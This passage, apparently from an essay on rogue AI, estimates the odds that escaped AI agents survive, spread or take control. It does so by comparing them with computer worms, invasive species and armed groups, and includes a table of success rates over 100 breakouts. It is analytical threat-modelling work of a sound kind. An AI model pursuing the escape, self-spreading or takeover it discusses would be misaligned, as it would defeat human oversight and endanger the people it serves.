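Armed groups may not be the best reference class for rogue AI. Computer worms are closer to AI in how they grow, because they copy themselves and spread through networks. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. Conficker is a good example of a worm that lasted without gaining much power. It appeared in 2008, infected millions of machines and was still on many of them years later, though its makers did surprisingly little with it.

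A traditional worm cannot invent a new method of attack once someone fixes the flaw it exploits, but a capable AI agent might. However, a worm is tiny and can run on almost any computer, while the most capable AI models need expensive hardware. The comparison with ILOVEYOU in *Algorithmic perfection* therefore fits small models much better than large ones.

A success rate for worms would be nearly meaningless without a clear rule for what counts as one worm. Security companies record hundreds of thousands of new malicious programs a day, most of them slight variations on older ones. Success would look extremely rare if we counted every variation, but normal if we counted only the worms whose names people remember.

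Biologists have better data on invasive species, which also arrive in small numbers and multiply. In *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996), Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule", which holds that about one in ten imported species gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Under this rule, a species that has already escaped has about a 1% chance of becoming a pest. But in 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found that about half of the vertebrate species introduced from Europe to North America or the reverse established themselves, and about half of those spread widely.

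Like lists of rebel groups, these figures can miss early failures, because a few animals that escape and die in their first winter may leave no record. Many species also arrive in places where nothing is trying to find them, an advantage that escaped AI agents might lack.

The next table shows what each rate would imply for 100 breakouts if each were an independent attempt.

| Reference class | Outcome | Rate per attempt | Chance of at least one in 100 |
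|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded armed groups | Takes control of a state | about 2% | 87% |
| Escaped species, by the tens rule | Becomes a pest | about 1% | 63% |
| Vertebrates introduced to Europe or North America | Spreads widely | about 25% | nearly 100% |

A successful pest may ruin crops without threatening a government, so the species rates are a better comparison for an AI population that survives and spreads than for one that takes over. For a single breakout, the choice between these reference classes changes the estimate by a factor of 25.

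The choice of class matters less for 100 independent breakouts, because all three classes make at least one success more likely than not. The assumption of independence then matters more. If all 100 breakouts involved copies of one model running on one company's computers, they might amount to little more than a single attempt, and the chance of any success would fall towards the figure in the third column.
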